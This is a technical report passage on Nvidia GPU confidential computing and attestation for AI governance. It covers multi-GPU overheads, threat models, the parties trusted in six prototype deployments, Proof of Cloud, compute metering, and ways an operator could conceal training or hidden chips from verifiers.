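Nvidia supported eight Hopper GPUs in one confidential virtual machine in 2025, and Pour Demain later used such a set-up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stated in April 2026 that GPU confidential computing could not yet span several GPUs, citing an earlier proposal by Petrie and others, but this claim was already out of date.

Nvidia released multi-GPU support for confidential computing in stages. Hopper's original confidential mode allowed one GPU per virtual machine. Nvidia then added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one virtual machine. Nvidia attests the switches as well as the GPUs in this mode. In August 2025, the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur described an eight-GPU mode for Blackwell too, but Nvidia's release notes from the same month still listed a limit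 of one GPU per virtual machine for Blackwell, described as temporary. A user in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later confirmed that eight B200s were working together with a newer driver.

Protected PCIe doesn't encrypt the data that GPUs in a server exchange over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection. A reply in another forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack on NVLink could expose the data, but adds that suitable equipment may be hard to get. Protected PCIe also can't change its encryption keys during a run. To get new keys, the operator has to shut down the virtual machine and start another.

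Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic with dedicated hardware. Asad and Grunseid found that this encryption slowed large direct transfers by 11% to 18% on four B200s. They put the loss at 10% for the collective operations that AI software uses to combine data from several GPUs, but their measurements work out to 16% for one operation and 13% for another. Small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

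The size of this loss depends on how the software divides the model among the GPUs. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of each layer and must combine their results before moving on. Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, this way. With prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, the loss was about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four.

The loss of speed is greater for short answers because reading the prompt requires heavy traffic between GPUs, and there are few later steps to spread it over. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs reached 14.4%. Many safety tests and benchmarks need much shorter answers, sometimes only the letter of a multiple-choice option. Evaluators are therefore likely to see losses nearer the high end of the range than a chat service would. Even a 14% loss is tolerable for a test that lasts a few hours.

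Pour Demain's 6.7% overhead for ordinary inference doesn't include NVLink encryption, because Hopper has none. The figure therefore doesn't measure the overhead of Blackwell's stronger protection.

### Why training can cost more

When a model runs on one GPU, its weights stay in GPU memory, and little besides commands, prompts and tokens crosses the encrypted link. Training on several GPUs involves far more traffic. In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a copy of the model and works on different examples. After each step, the GPUs must exchange and average their gradients, the numbers that specify how to adjust each parameter. A model with 1.5 billion parameters has 1.5 billion gradients, or 6 gigabytes at four bytes each.

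*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published slowdowns, about 8 times on average (8.68 in the current version) and 41.6 times at worst. The paper covers six older models, including two image classifiers and two sizes of GPT-2, on four GPUs.

To average their gradients, *n* GPUs pass pieces around a ring. They need *n* − 1 rounds to add the pieces up and another *n* − 1 to distribute the totals. In each round, every GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. Training software also splits the gradients into *k* batches, so that it can send some while still computing others. The number of cryptographic operations for each GPU in one training step is therefore

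$$2 \times 2(n-1) \times k = 4k(n-1).$$

The smallest image classifier has 5 batches, which makes 60 operations on four GPUs. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 142 batches, which makes 1,704 operations. GPT-2 XL ran 41.6 times slower, although the body of the paper gives a higher figure, 42.36, for the next size down. On eight GPUs, GPT-2 XL ran 81.8 times slower.

These figures come from encryption code that Lee and colleagues wrote and ran on the GPUs' general-purpose processing units, because they had no Nvidia driver for confidential training across several GPUs. They checked the code against a real H100 in confidential mode, and training times agreed within 16% for the image classifiers and about 1.3% on average for the language models. But that check used one GPU, so it could test only traffic between the CPU and the GPU. The code also imitates encryption between GPUs, which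 Hopper systems don't have and Blackwell systems perform with dedicated circuits, so the figures don't describe the performance of Nvidia's hardware.

The settings also made the slowdown worse. GPT-2 XL trained on one example per GPU at a time, so each step did little computation but still required a full exchange of gradients. The default settings sent those gradients in small batches, which suits ordinary training, where many small exchanges add little time. When Lee and colleagues made the batches larger, the slowdown for GPT-2 XL fell from 41.6 times to 3.03 times on four GPUs, and to 1.62 times on two. Another training method, which divides the parameters among the GPUs instead of copying them all to each one, took only 21% longer on two GPUs.

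Asad and Grunseid measured training on real hardware, using eight B200s and models developed in-house.

| Model | Time per step, confidential mode off | Time per step, confidential mode on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

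They put the overhead at 10% to 13%, which leaves out the 8-bit run. They recommend 16-bit training in confidential mode, and 16-bit was faster for this model anyway. All the extra time came from encrypted communication between the GPUs. Software patches can't remove it, though they can remove the single-GPU losses in inference.

The same percentage slowdown also matters more in training than in an audit. If the 13% held for a large cluster, a 90-day training run would take almost 12 days longer. A developer might accept that delay to protect its own secrets, but is less likely to accept it voluntarily for a regulator's benefit.

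### Beyond one server

Asad and Grunseid measured the 13% on only one server, so it is unknown whether it would hold for a cluster. Large training runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is right that attesting such a run is much harder, even though it puts the present limit at one GPU instead of one server.

Ordinary clusters use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. According to Nvidia's release notes, this feature doesn't work in confidential mode. Data for another server therefore have to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU. Each transfer between CPU and GPU uses the slow encrypted link.

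A rough calculation gives an idea of the cost. Suppose many eight-GPU servers each train a copy of the 41-billion-parameter model above. At two bytes per gradient, each GPU holds about 10 gigabytes of gradients. In a large ring, it sends and receives roughly twice that amount per step. At 10 gigabytes per second, this takes

$$\frac{20}{10} + \frac{20}{10} = 4 \text{ seconds,}$$

or about a quarter of the 15.8-second step. The software might hide some of this behind computation. On the other hand, the estimate ignores the network and the CPUs' own encryption, and the link ran at only 3.5 gigabytes per second in one of the tests. It suggests that confidential training across servers would be noticeably slower but not 40 times slower. Only a measurement can settle it.

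Newer hardware may remove the need for bounce buffers. A standard called TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine trust a GPU or network card enough to exchange data with it directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as an option for Blackwell when the CPU, firmware and drivers all support it, but Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet have that support. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing across an entire rack for the Vera Rubin NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs by NVLink. That would be nine times as many GPUs as in any of the six cases, but still far fewer than a large training run needs.

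Both speed and scale remain to be shown. None of the six cases tried to verify a job running across hundreds of servers. Each server has its own CPU and produces its own attestation, so a verifier would have to establish that all the attested machines took part in the same job and that no unattested machine did.

### The six cases compared

For a typical evaluation on one server, discussion and approval will probably take more time than either attestation or the slowdown adds. In a one-hour test, attestation adds a few seconds and a 7% slowdown adds about four minutes, while OpenMined's participants spent almost 27 minutes on discussion and approval.

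Only Pour Demain used more than one GPU for a single workload. The table omits the prototypes that identify GPUs by their physical traits, because they use neither signed reports nor confidential mode.

| Case | Hardware | GPUs | Model size (parameters) | Workload | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security: AIGovTool | Intel CPU with SGX | 0 | Not reported | Classifying chest X-rays | Not reported |
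| Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security: AICert | Azure virtual TPM, A100 by default | 1, not attested | 1.1 billion | Fine-tuning | Not reported |
| OpenMined, UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic | AMD CPU with SEV-SNP, H100 | 1 | At most 1.5 billion | Five biology questions | Not reported |
| Google DeepMind: AVERI's test | Intel CPU with TDX, H100 | 1 | Not reported | Secret prompts about hazards | Not reported |
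| Pour Demain | H200 | 8 | About 744 billion | Inference, with and without inspection | 6.7% without inspection, 33.4% with it |
| Audit certificates: Attestable Audits | CPU with AWS Nitro Enclaves | 0 | 8 billion | 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks | About 10% fewer tokens per second, 2.2 times the cost |
| Audit certificates: CACTEE | SGX controller, AMD CPU, H100 | 1 | 135 million | Testing a model, describing datasets, building software | Not reported |
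| Location: H100 prototype | H100 | Not reported | No model | Signing timed challenges | Not reported |

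## Whom the prototypes trusted and whom they guarded against

The protections that cause those overheads guard against an administrator at a cloud company, who controls the software on the host machine but is unlikely to take the server apart. In governance, the party being checked is often the chip's owner, which keeps the server in its own building, can work on it for months, and may be a state.

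### From a cloud administrator to a chip's owner

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes four kinds of attacker. Each has a likely counterpart when an outside party checks AI hardware.

| Attacker | Likely counterpart in governance | Do chip makers promise protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same server | Another tenant of a shared data center | Yes |
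| A malicious administrator of the host | Staff of the developer or its cloud company | Yes |
| Someone with physical access | The chip's owner | At most against basic attacks |
| The manufacturer, or someone who can coerce its suppliers | A state with power over a chip maker | No |

ANSSI recommends confidential computing as an extra layer of defense, but considers it too weak to stop "a hostile administrator performing targeted, active attacks", because people have regularly circumvented it since it appeared ten years ago. It also points out that the cloud company often supplies some of the software inside a confidential virtual machine, including the firmware that starts it. In October 2025, ANSSI found no cloud that let customers attest every step of the virtual machine's startup.

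Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume the hardest case, in which an outsider can trust neither the host nor the GPU. They argue that Nvidia's confidential mode does not fully address well-resourced attackers. Their alternative uses no secret keys and estimates how busy a GPU is from how quickly it solves computing puzzles, much like fingerprinting a GPU by its physical traits. They describe the results as heuristic indicators, so the method cannot yet replace a signature.

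### The trusted parties, case by case

The outside party had to trust several companies in each prototype, and some companies filled more than one role.

| Case | GPU maker | CPU maker | Who held the machine | Who signed or checked the attestation | Who wrote the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGovTool | No GPU | Intel | Microsoft in the demonstration, the borrower in a real lease | The custodian's own server | Mithril Security |
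| AICert | Nvidia, without evidence from the chip | No CPU evidence | Microsoft | Microsoft's virtual TPM | Mithril Security, Axolotl's developers |
| OpenMined's pilot | Nvidia | AMD | Microsoft | Microsoft and Nvidia | OpenMined, the author of the test |
| AVERI's test of Gemini | Nvidia | Intel | Google | Google for the CPU, unclear for the GPU | Google, OpenMined |
| Pour Demain | Nvidia | Unclear | Unclear, but Tinfoil ran the service | Unclear | Tinfoil, the UK AI Security Institute, vLLM's developers |
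| Attestable Audits | No GPU | AWS, as maker of the enclave technology | AWS | AWS | Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor |
| CACTEE | Nvidia, without a report in the certificate | Intel and AMD | A cloud provider | Intel for the controller, the controller for the rest | Akkus and Rimac, the author of the test |
| H100 location prototype | Nvidia | Unclear | Unclear, but Google held the landmarks | Unclear | Unclear |

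In OpenMined's pilot, Anthropic and the UK institute hid their assets from each other on a machine Microsoft owned. Attestable Audits likewise assumes that a third party owns the machine. This arrangement suits confidential computing well, because the party with physical access has little interest in the result. In AVERI's test, however, the enclave had to hide the prompts from Google, which held the machine.

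AIGovTool is designed to guard against a borrower who wants to copy the weights, and the location prototype against a smuggler who wants to hide a chip. These are the hardest adversaries because they have both a motive and the hardware. No such adversary is known to have tried to defeat either prototype.

An outside party needs to trust the code's authors less if it reads the code or hires someone who can, but it can't check the GPU's firmware this way because Nvidia keeps it closed.

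### Anyone can run a verifier

A common answer to worries about attestation services is that an auditor can run a local verifier instead. Two regulators who distrust each other could check the same report separately and compare results.

An auditor who runs the verifier is better protected from a false verdict than one who relies on a cloud company's service. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls Microsoft's service a "proprietary black box" whose users trust a signature from Microsoft instead of checking the hardware's attestation themselves.

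Every verifier relies on Nvidia's root certificate, reference values and revocation data, as Gu and colleagues found. If Nvidia certified a key that wasn't in any GPU, an honest verifier would accept reports signed with it. The verifier would also accept altered firmware if Nvidia signed reference values for it. Nothing suggests that Nvidia has done either of these things, but an auditor can't rule them out by running more verifiers.

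The same applies to the fused identity keys. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, writes that Nvidia destroys all copies of each private key during manufacturing, but outsiders have to take the company's word for it. A bank that rents a GPU can reasonably accept that, but a government negotiating an AI agreement with the United States might not, since Nvidia is an American company and the US government could pressure it. The auditor could archive Nvidia's signed reference values and refuse new ones until it had reviewed the change, but it would have only hashes to review unless Nvidia also opened its firmware.

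### What Nvidia excludes

The protection promised in Nvidia's 2023 white paper and the 2025 update by Nertney and Mandakolathur covers software attacks, rollbacks to vulnerable older software, and basic physical attacks, such as reading data as it passes between chips. Both documents exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service.

The promise about basic attacks extends to the server's main memory. However, the CPU protects that memory, and Rezabek and colleagues note that both Intel and AMD exclude active tampering with it. An outside party that relies on both the CPU and the GPU therefore gets only the CPU makers' weaker promise. Nvidia has also become more cautious, and its 2026 guide, *Trust & Threat Model*, excludes all physical attacks and side channels (unintended leaks through, for example, timing or power use).

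Researchers have broken protections of this kind with physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment.

The 2026 guide covers a company that runs someone else's model on its own servers. This is the same arrangement as AIGovTool's lease, with a GPU added, and again the machine can read the weights only after it passes attestation. The operator is trusted to launch the machine correctly and keep it available, but not to see the decrypted weights. Physical attacks are out of scope, even though the operator has the server in its building.

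Nvidia's guide also excludes a malicious software image from the model's provider, faults in the program that runs the model, and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service. The malicious image is the most serious exclusion for an audit, because Nvidia trusts the model's provider to define the approved workload, whereas an auditor may suspect that provider of preparing an image to cheat the audit. For deployments that need more assurance, Nvidia suggests source review, third-party audits or reproducible builds, all of which take human work that attestation can't replace.

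Denial of service is a smaller concern for customers, who can complain or move to another cloud. But a chip's owner can switch the machine off when an auditor asks for evidence. A governance scheme would need a rule for this, probably treating a lack of response within some period as a failure.

### What independent researchers could examine

Gu and colleagues' study of the H100 is the most detailed outside analysis of the design, but they could examine only part of it. Their server had eight H100s, but its confidential mode supported only one GPU per virtual machine. They discuss the multi-GPU modes only in theory, so they did not test the set-up that Pour Demain used.

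The researchers used Nvidia's open-source kernel driver, which they could modify and observe, to trace six routes by which data travel between the virtual machine and the GPU. The first five carry commands, memory transfers, error reports and similar traffic. Encryption covered most of the content on these routes, but the host could still see some control information and might be able to alter it in places. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia.

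CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, uses the sixth route to carry the model's weights, the user's data and the program itself. This route matters most to an evaluator with secret prompts or a developer with secret weights. Gu and colleagues list its security as unknown because the relevant parts of CUDA are closed-source. They expect CUDA to encrypt everything important, but call this "reasoned speculation".

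The GPU's internal firmware was also inaccessible. An Nvidia talk attributes attestation to one security processor on the chip, while Nvidia's patents attribute it to another, and Gu and colleagues could not determine for certain which one does it. They consider the discrepancy harmless because both processors are inside the trusted area.

Other outside reviews include CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, which evaluates Intel TDX machines with H100s on Google Cloud. But official certification is lacking. ANSSI writes that Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, has no profile covering this kind of remote execution.

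### When weaker protection may be enough

The organizations in OpenMined's and Google's pilots had chosen to work together. Their most likely problems were a log that kept the prompts or an employee who copied a file, neither of which involves opening a server. A deliberate physical attack would take planning, and the company could lose its partners if anyone found out. Protection against software attacks and accidents is probably enough for test questions, which an evaluator can eventually replace.

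This reply becomes less convincing as the stakes rise. A company that could lose the right to sell a model has more reason to cheat, and a foreign intelligence service that wants the weights has no commercial reputation to protect.

Another defense is to control access to the building. ANSSI advises users who distrust their cloud provider to switch to one they trust or to run dedicated hardware in a controlled site, with confidential computing as an extra layer. An AI audit could take place in a data center guarded by a neutral body, or on a developer's premises with seals, cameras and inspectors. This gives up some of the appeal of attestation, which is meant to let people check a machine remotely. Still, the inspectors would only need to establish that nobody had tampered with the machines, without seeing the weights or the data. No published account of the prototypes describes such an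 arrangement.

### Proof of Cloud

Attestation doesn't reveal where a machine is, so a genuine Intel server in a private laboratory produces the same valid reports as one in a guarded data center. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that chip makers implicitly assume the data center is trustworthy, and that this assumption should require proof.

A cloud company's own attestation service already provides some of that proof. As *TEE engineering Part 1* explains, Microsoft's signature certifies that the enclave is running in Microsoft's cloud, which Intel's signature alone does not show. But users then have to trust Microsoft's assessment of everything else.

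Rezabek and colleagues' design, Proof of Cloud, combines the CPU's signature with one from a TPM that the cloud company has certified. The stronger version uses a whole rented server with a physical TPM chip. The renter can install any host software, so the design treats that software as hostile.

1. The cloud company issues a certificate for the TPM's permanent key, which confirms that the chip belongs to one of its servers.
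2. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the host software and records the results in the TPM.
3. The host software includes a virtual TPM for the confidential virtual machine. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the physical TPM holds the approved measurements, and the physical TPM signs a hash of the public key.
4. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key in its own report, which the CPU side signs.
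5. The verifier checks both chains of signatures, the nonce and the matching hashes. It also compares the startup measurements in the two reports.

The last step is meant to expose an operator who runs the virtual machine in a laboratory and relays the TPM requests to a genuine cloud server. If a different virtual TPM answers, its key won't match the hash in the CPU's report. If the operator alters the cloud server's host software to help with the deception, the measurements change and the signing key stops working. Two servers with the same software produce identical startup measurements, so the cloud company's certificate is needed to identify the particular machine.

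A weaker version works on ordinary rented virtual machines, where the cloud company runs both the host software and the virtual TPM, so the link between the two reports depends on the company operating its systems honestly.

Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX and ran each timed operation 500 times. The virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to sign a report, the CPU attestation took 0.05, and the comparison took 0.2:

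$$0.3 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.55 \text{ seconds.}$$

They round this to 0.6. It is a sum of separate timings, not a measurement of the whole procedure, and it uses the figures for ordinary virtual machines. The physical TPM took 0.55 seconds, and CPU attestation on a local server took 1.1. With those figures the total is

$$0.55 + 1.1 + 0.2 = 1.85 \text{ seconds,}$$

which is probably closer to the cost of the stronger version. Either delay is trivial for an evaluation. The timings show only that the design is practical. The case for its security is a formal proof, which assumes an attacker who controls the host's software but never touches the hardware.

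### What Proof of Cloud assumes

The design assumes that the cloud company won't tamper with its own servers and that it issues certificates honestly. It also assumes that nobody has compromised a server before it arrives, that someone erases the sensitive keys when a server leaves, and that Intel and the TPM's maker are honest. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from an attack, and they describe the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party".

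Microsoft roughly fit that description in OpenMined's pilot, but the pilot's AMD processor lacks the running measurement registers that the design needs. AVERI's test used a suitable Intel processor, but Google had a stake in the outcome. Proof of Cloud would have confirmed only that the prompts were in Google's building. A developer with its own data center would be certifying itself. The argument from reputation also fails if a state can order its cloud companies to cooperate.

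A different certifier could solve part of this problem. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could vouch for hardware outside the cloud, using tamper-evident enclosures and records of intrusions. For AI, this would combine Proof of Cloud with a supervised site. Inspectors would certify the TPMs and seal the servers, and remote verifiers could then check that a workload was running on one of those servers.

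Simpler ownership checks already exist. Google now has a public registry where anyone can look up the processor identifier from a TDX report and see whether the machine belongs to Google, according to *Flashbots attestation verification now supports Google Cloud 'provenance checks'*. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, an industry group, maintains a similar database. These checks identify a server's owner but don't show whether its host software is in an approved state.

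The certificates for virtual TPMs often also name the cloud region and zone. Rezabek and colleagues treat this as private and propose a cryptographic proof that would hide it, but an export-control authority would want to see it. If the authority trusted the cloud company's records, it could use the certificate to place a machine in a region without timing signals. The prototype covered only CPUs, so the authority would need separate evidence that a particular GPU was attached to the certified server.

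## Governance claims the prototypes did not test

Governance proposals often concern everything an operator does with its chips, while an attestation covers one machine that the operator chose to present. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* examines how rival states could check each other's largest AI projects. It says the inspecting side must establish four things: that the operator described its declared work accurately, that this work followed the rules, that no other large-scale work ran in the declared data centers, and that the operator has no hidden data centers. The six cases dealt almost entirely with declared work.

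*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists more specific claims, drawing on a 2024 workshop of hardware, machine learning and policy researchers. These include claims about how much computation a training run used, which data and safety tests went into it, how many chips the operator connected, and where those chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms for proving or enforcing such claims by how close they are to practical use.

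In the table, "shown" means that at least one of the six cases produced the evidence in normal operation, not that the evidence survived an attack.

| Claim | Status | Closest evidence from the six cases |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | Shown | OpenMined's pilot included a check of its H100 |
| Agreed code ran on agreed inputs | Partly shown | Attestable Audits and CACTEE, with small models |
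| A model came from the declared code and data | Partly shown | AICert, for fine-tuning, with Microsoft vouching for the machine |
| The public gets the model that the auditor tested | Partly shown | Attestable Audits, on a CPU |
| The chip is in a permitted country | Partly shown | An H100 demonstration without published measurements |
| A job used only the declared chips | Untested | Pour Demain's eight GPUs, with no attempt to add a hidden one |
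| A training run stayed below a compute limit | Untested | AICert's software estimate for one small job |
| A machine did no forbidden work between reports | Untested | None |
| Every chip an operator owns is reporting | Untested | None |
| A refusal to report can be told from a fault | Untested | None |

The approval in the top row is Nvidia's. No regulator took part in deciding which firmware was acceptable.

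Most of the untested claims are that something did not happen. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the burden of proof for such claims asymmetric. One record of a forbidden training run would prove a violation, but an operator can prove it never carried one out only by accounting for all its chips at all times.

### Counting a training run's operations

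The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Such rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check these figures.

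A startup attestation can't supply the figure, because the GPU signs it before the work begins. Suppose 1,000 GPUs each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, a plausible rate for H100s in training. To reach the EU threshold they would need

$$\frac{10^{25}}{1{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 289 \text{ days.}$$

Their startup reports would look the same whether the run lasted 30 days or 300.

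The missing piece is a meter inside the chip that the owner can't reset. The chip would sign a reading at the start and end of a run, and the verifier would calculate the difference. O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument for counting clock cycles, which are easy to track and relatively hard to tamper with. Multiplying the cycles by the most operations the chip can do in one cycle gives an upper bound on the computation. This bound can prove that a run stayed under a limit, but it can also wrongly implicate an honest developer. If the GPUs worked at 40% of their maximum, the bound would be 2.5 times the true figure, and a run at half the limit would appear to exceed it.

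The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory traffic and power, but Nvidia built them for debugging. Monfared and colleagues write that whoever controls the host can reset, forge or suppress such counters. None of the published accounts of the six cases describes a signed reading from these counters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes on-chip metering as needing research and development. It cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to 4 years to build, and a further 4 years to reach enough of the chips in use.

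Even with a perfect meter, a developer could hide the size of a training run by splitting it into smaller jobs. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, and its developers could in theory have presented the work as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations each. To calculate the total, a verifier would need a certificate for each job with the hash of the weights it started from and the hash of the weights it produced. CACTEE's certificates can already include earlier certificates in this way, though nobody has used them to total up computation. The verifier would also have to reject any job that started from weights with no certificate, because otherwise the developer could show only the last of the 58 jobs.

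Certificates for a finished model can also fail to reveal that a larger model was used to train it. A developer could train a model above the limit, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The smaller model's certificate would accurately show that it was below the limit. Only a record of everything the developer's chips did would reveal the larger model.

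### Work between two reports

A GPU could attest in the morning, restart with confidential mode off, run a forbidden training job all day, then restart and attest again in the evening. Both reports would be true, because each describes only the GPU's state when the GPU signed it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several ways to show that approved firmware stayed in place the whole time:

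- a firmware update that permanently removes the option to turn off secure boot
- a counter in the hardware that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware
- requests for attestation at random times, which the chip must answer quickly
- outside sensors, such as electricity meters, that show whether the chip kept running.

Random requests are the closest to what the prototypes did, since a verifier could send them to today's GPUs. However, they don't work in a data center that keeps its machines off the internet. A GPU could also restart and do other work between requests, although more frequent requests would make this less worthwhile.

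Approved firmware would also have to keep a record of every job, and the operator might delete the record of a forbidden one. To expose deletions, the chip could number its certificates and store the count where the owner can't change it. An operator who hands over certificates 41, 42 and 44 would then have to explain the missing 43. The firmware would also need to identify what each job does well enough to describe it. Checking only inputs and outputs would not be enough, because an operator could disguise a model's weights as some other output.

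The records still have to account for all the computing the chips could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a tamper-resistant processor that monitors an AI chip's traffic, calls this compute accounting. The operator proves that none of its recorded jobs contributed to a forbidden run and that the jobs together used the data center's full capacity. The processor would attest to any time a chip was idle or offline.

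For example, 1,000 GPUs have a capacity of 720,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If certificates cover 650,000 hours and the chips were verifiably idle for 40,000, then

$$720{,}000 - 650{,}000 - 40{,}000 = 30{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

remain unexplained. That is enough to run all 1,000 GPUs for 30 hours, or about 42 of them for the whole month. A regulator would have to decide in advance how large a remainder to tolerate. The processor is still at an early design stage, and none of the six cases tried to reconcile its certificates with a machine's total capacity.

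### Timing puzzles on a GPU

Monfared and colleagues came closest to measuring GPU use, building four kinds of computing puzzle. A challenger sends the GPU a puzzle with a fresh random input, checks the answer, and times the response. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should come late.

| Task | What the GPU has to do | What it puts under load | GPU tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try inputs until one gives a hash below a target | General-purpose units and memory | T4 |
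| Delay function | Square large numbers in a long chain, where each step needs the previous result | General-purpose units | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices | Tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI | H100 |
| Memory residency | Hash a large block of random data that should be in the GPU's memory | Memory | H100 |

Competing workloads affected proof of work, the delay function and the matrix puzzle. On the T4, an older and much smaller data-center GPU, proof of work took longer while a language model with 1.1 billion parameters was running, and longer still with a 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models also slowed the matrix puzzle more on the H100.

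Solving times for proof of work vary a great deal, because a lucky guess can come early or late. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of *n* puzzles has a relative error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{or } 10\% \text{ for } n = 100.$$

Detecting a small slowdown would take hundreds of puzzles. The delay function gave much steadier times than the puzzles. All three tasks have to run almost continuously, which raised power use and noticeably slowed the language models.

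A slow answer to a puzzle shows that the GPU was running something else but doesn't identify it, because a permitted chatbot and a forbidden training run would both delay the answer. The competing programs in the experiments were language models answering requests, so the results also don't show how training would affect answer times.

The memory test needs only occasional challenges. The challenger fills 60 gigabytes of the GPU's memory with random data. At an unpredictable moment within the next two minutes, it sends a new random number, and the GPU has to hash the data together with that number. If the owner has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the data has to be fetched over a much slower link. Across 550 measurements on an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds to the response time. A 72-billion-parameter model was too large to fit beside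 the data and could be detected from the delay. The difference was still clear when the challenger was remote.

This test takes up three-quarters of the 80 gigabytes of memory an H100 normally has. It used almost no extra power and barely slowed a model small enough to fit in the remaining memory. The test might suit chips that an operator claims to have set aside, but it would be impractical for chips in daily use. Passing it also would not rule out a large training run, because training software can divide a model among many GPUs, and a thousand GPUs with 20 gigabytes free on each have 20 terabytes in total.

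Monfared and colleagues set no formal threshold for a suspicious delay and report no rates of false alarms or missed violations. They add a check that identifies the GPU's model from small rounding differences in its arithmetic, but it can't tell one H100 from another, so a different H100 could answer the challenges. The owner would have to keep that GPU free, so this only helps someone who has chips the challenger doesn't know about.

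### Measuring a GPU's electric current

In a newer experiment, Kimpson (2026) monitored a GPU from outside without giving it extra work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes how he placed a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the current in a wire, around the GPU's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. He fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference, so that anything unfamiliar would set off an alarm. The verifier therefore doesn't need examples of forbidden work or of ways to hide it.

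The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. This is much stronger evidence about use than the puzzles provide, because Kimpson tested training and measured the errors.

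The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A single alarm is a poor basis for a rate, but if 1,000 GPUs each produced false alarms that often, an inspector would face

$$\frac{1{,}000}{8.8} \approx 114$$

every hour. The method also depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. That kind of mistake is at least obvious. A corrupt recording is more worrying, since an operator who slipped some training into the "permitted" sample might teach the monitor to accept it.

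A coil has to sit on every GPU that matters, and someone has to make sure it stays there. Attestation could help by identifying the GPU beside the coil, but nobody has combined the two. An inspector also cannot use a coil to learn about a GPU in another building.

### 1,000 declared GPUs and 200 hidden ones

Suppose an operator owns 1,200 GPUs but doesn't declare 200 of them. The other 1,000 all produce accurate attestations and pass every check.

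| Question | What the 1,000 attestations establish | What a complete inventory adds |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips genuine, and are there really 1,000? | Yes, because each has its own key | Nothing |
| What firmware did they run when they reported? | The approved versions | Nothing |
| How many GPUs does the operator own? | At least 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Which GPUs have not reported? | Nothing | The serial numbers of the other 200 |
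| What have those 200 been doing? | Nothing | Nothing |

The verifier receives valid reports from all 1,000 declared GPUs and cannot tell that there are 1,200. Checking the declared GPUs more often or more thoroughly would not help, because the other 200 are not on the list.

An inventory has to come from someone other than the operator, most obviously the manufacturer, which knows how many chips it made and who bought them. A regulator could compare the identifiers in the attestations with those in a sales registry and ask about any discrepancies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such a registry as achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. But if a shell company bought the 200 GPUs, the regulator would find 200 chips registered to that company with no attestations, and nothing to connect them to this operator.

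Chips also change owners after the sale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes following a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, using inspections and perhaps cameras. It acknowledges that chips already sold would be a challenge, because an inspector would have to find out afterward who owns them and where they are.

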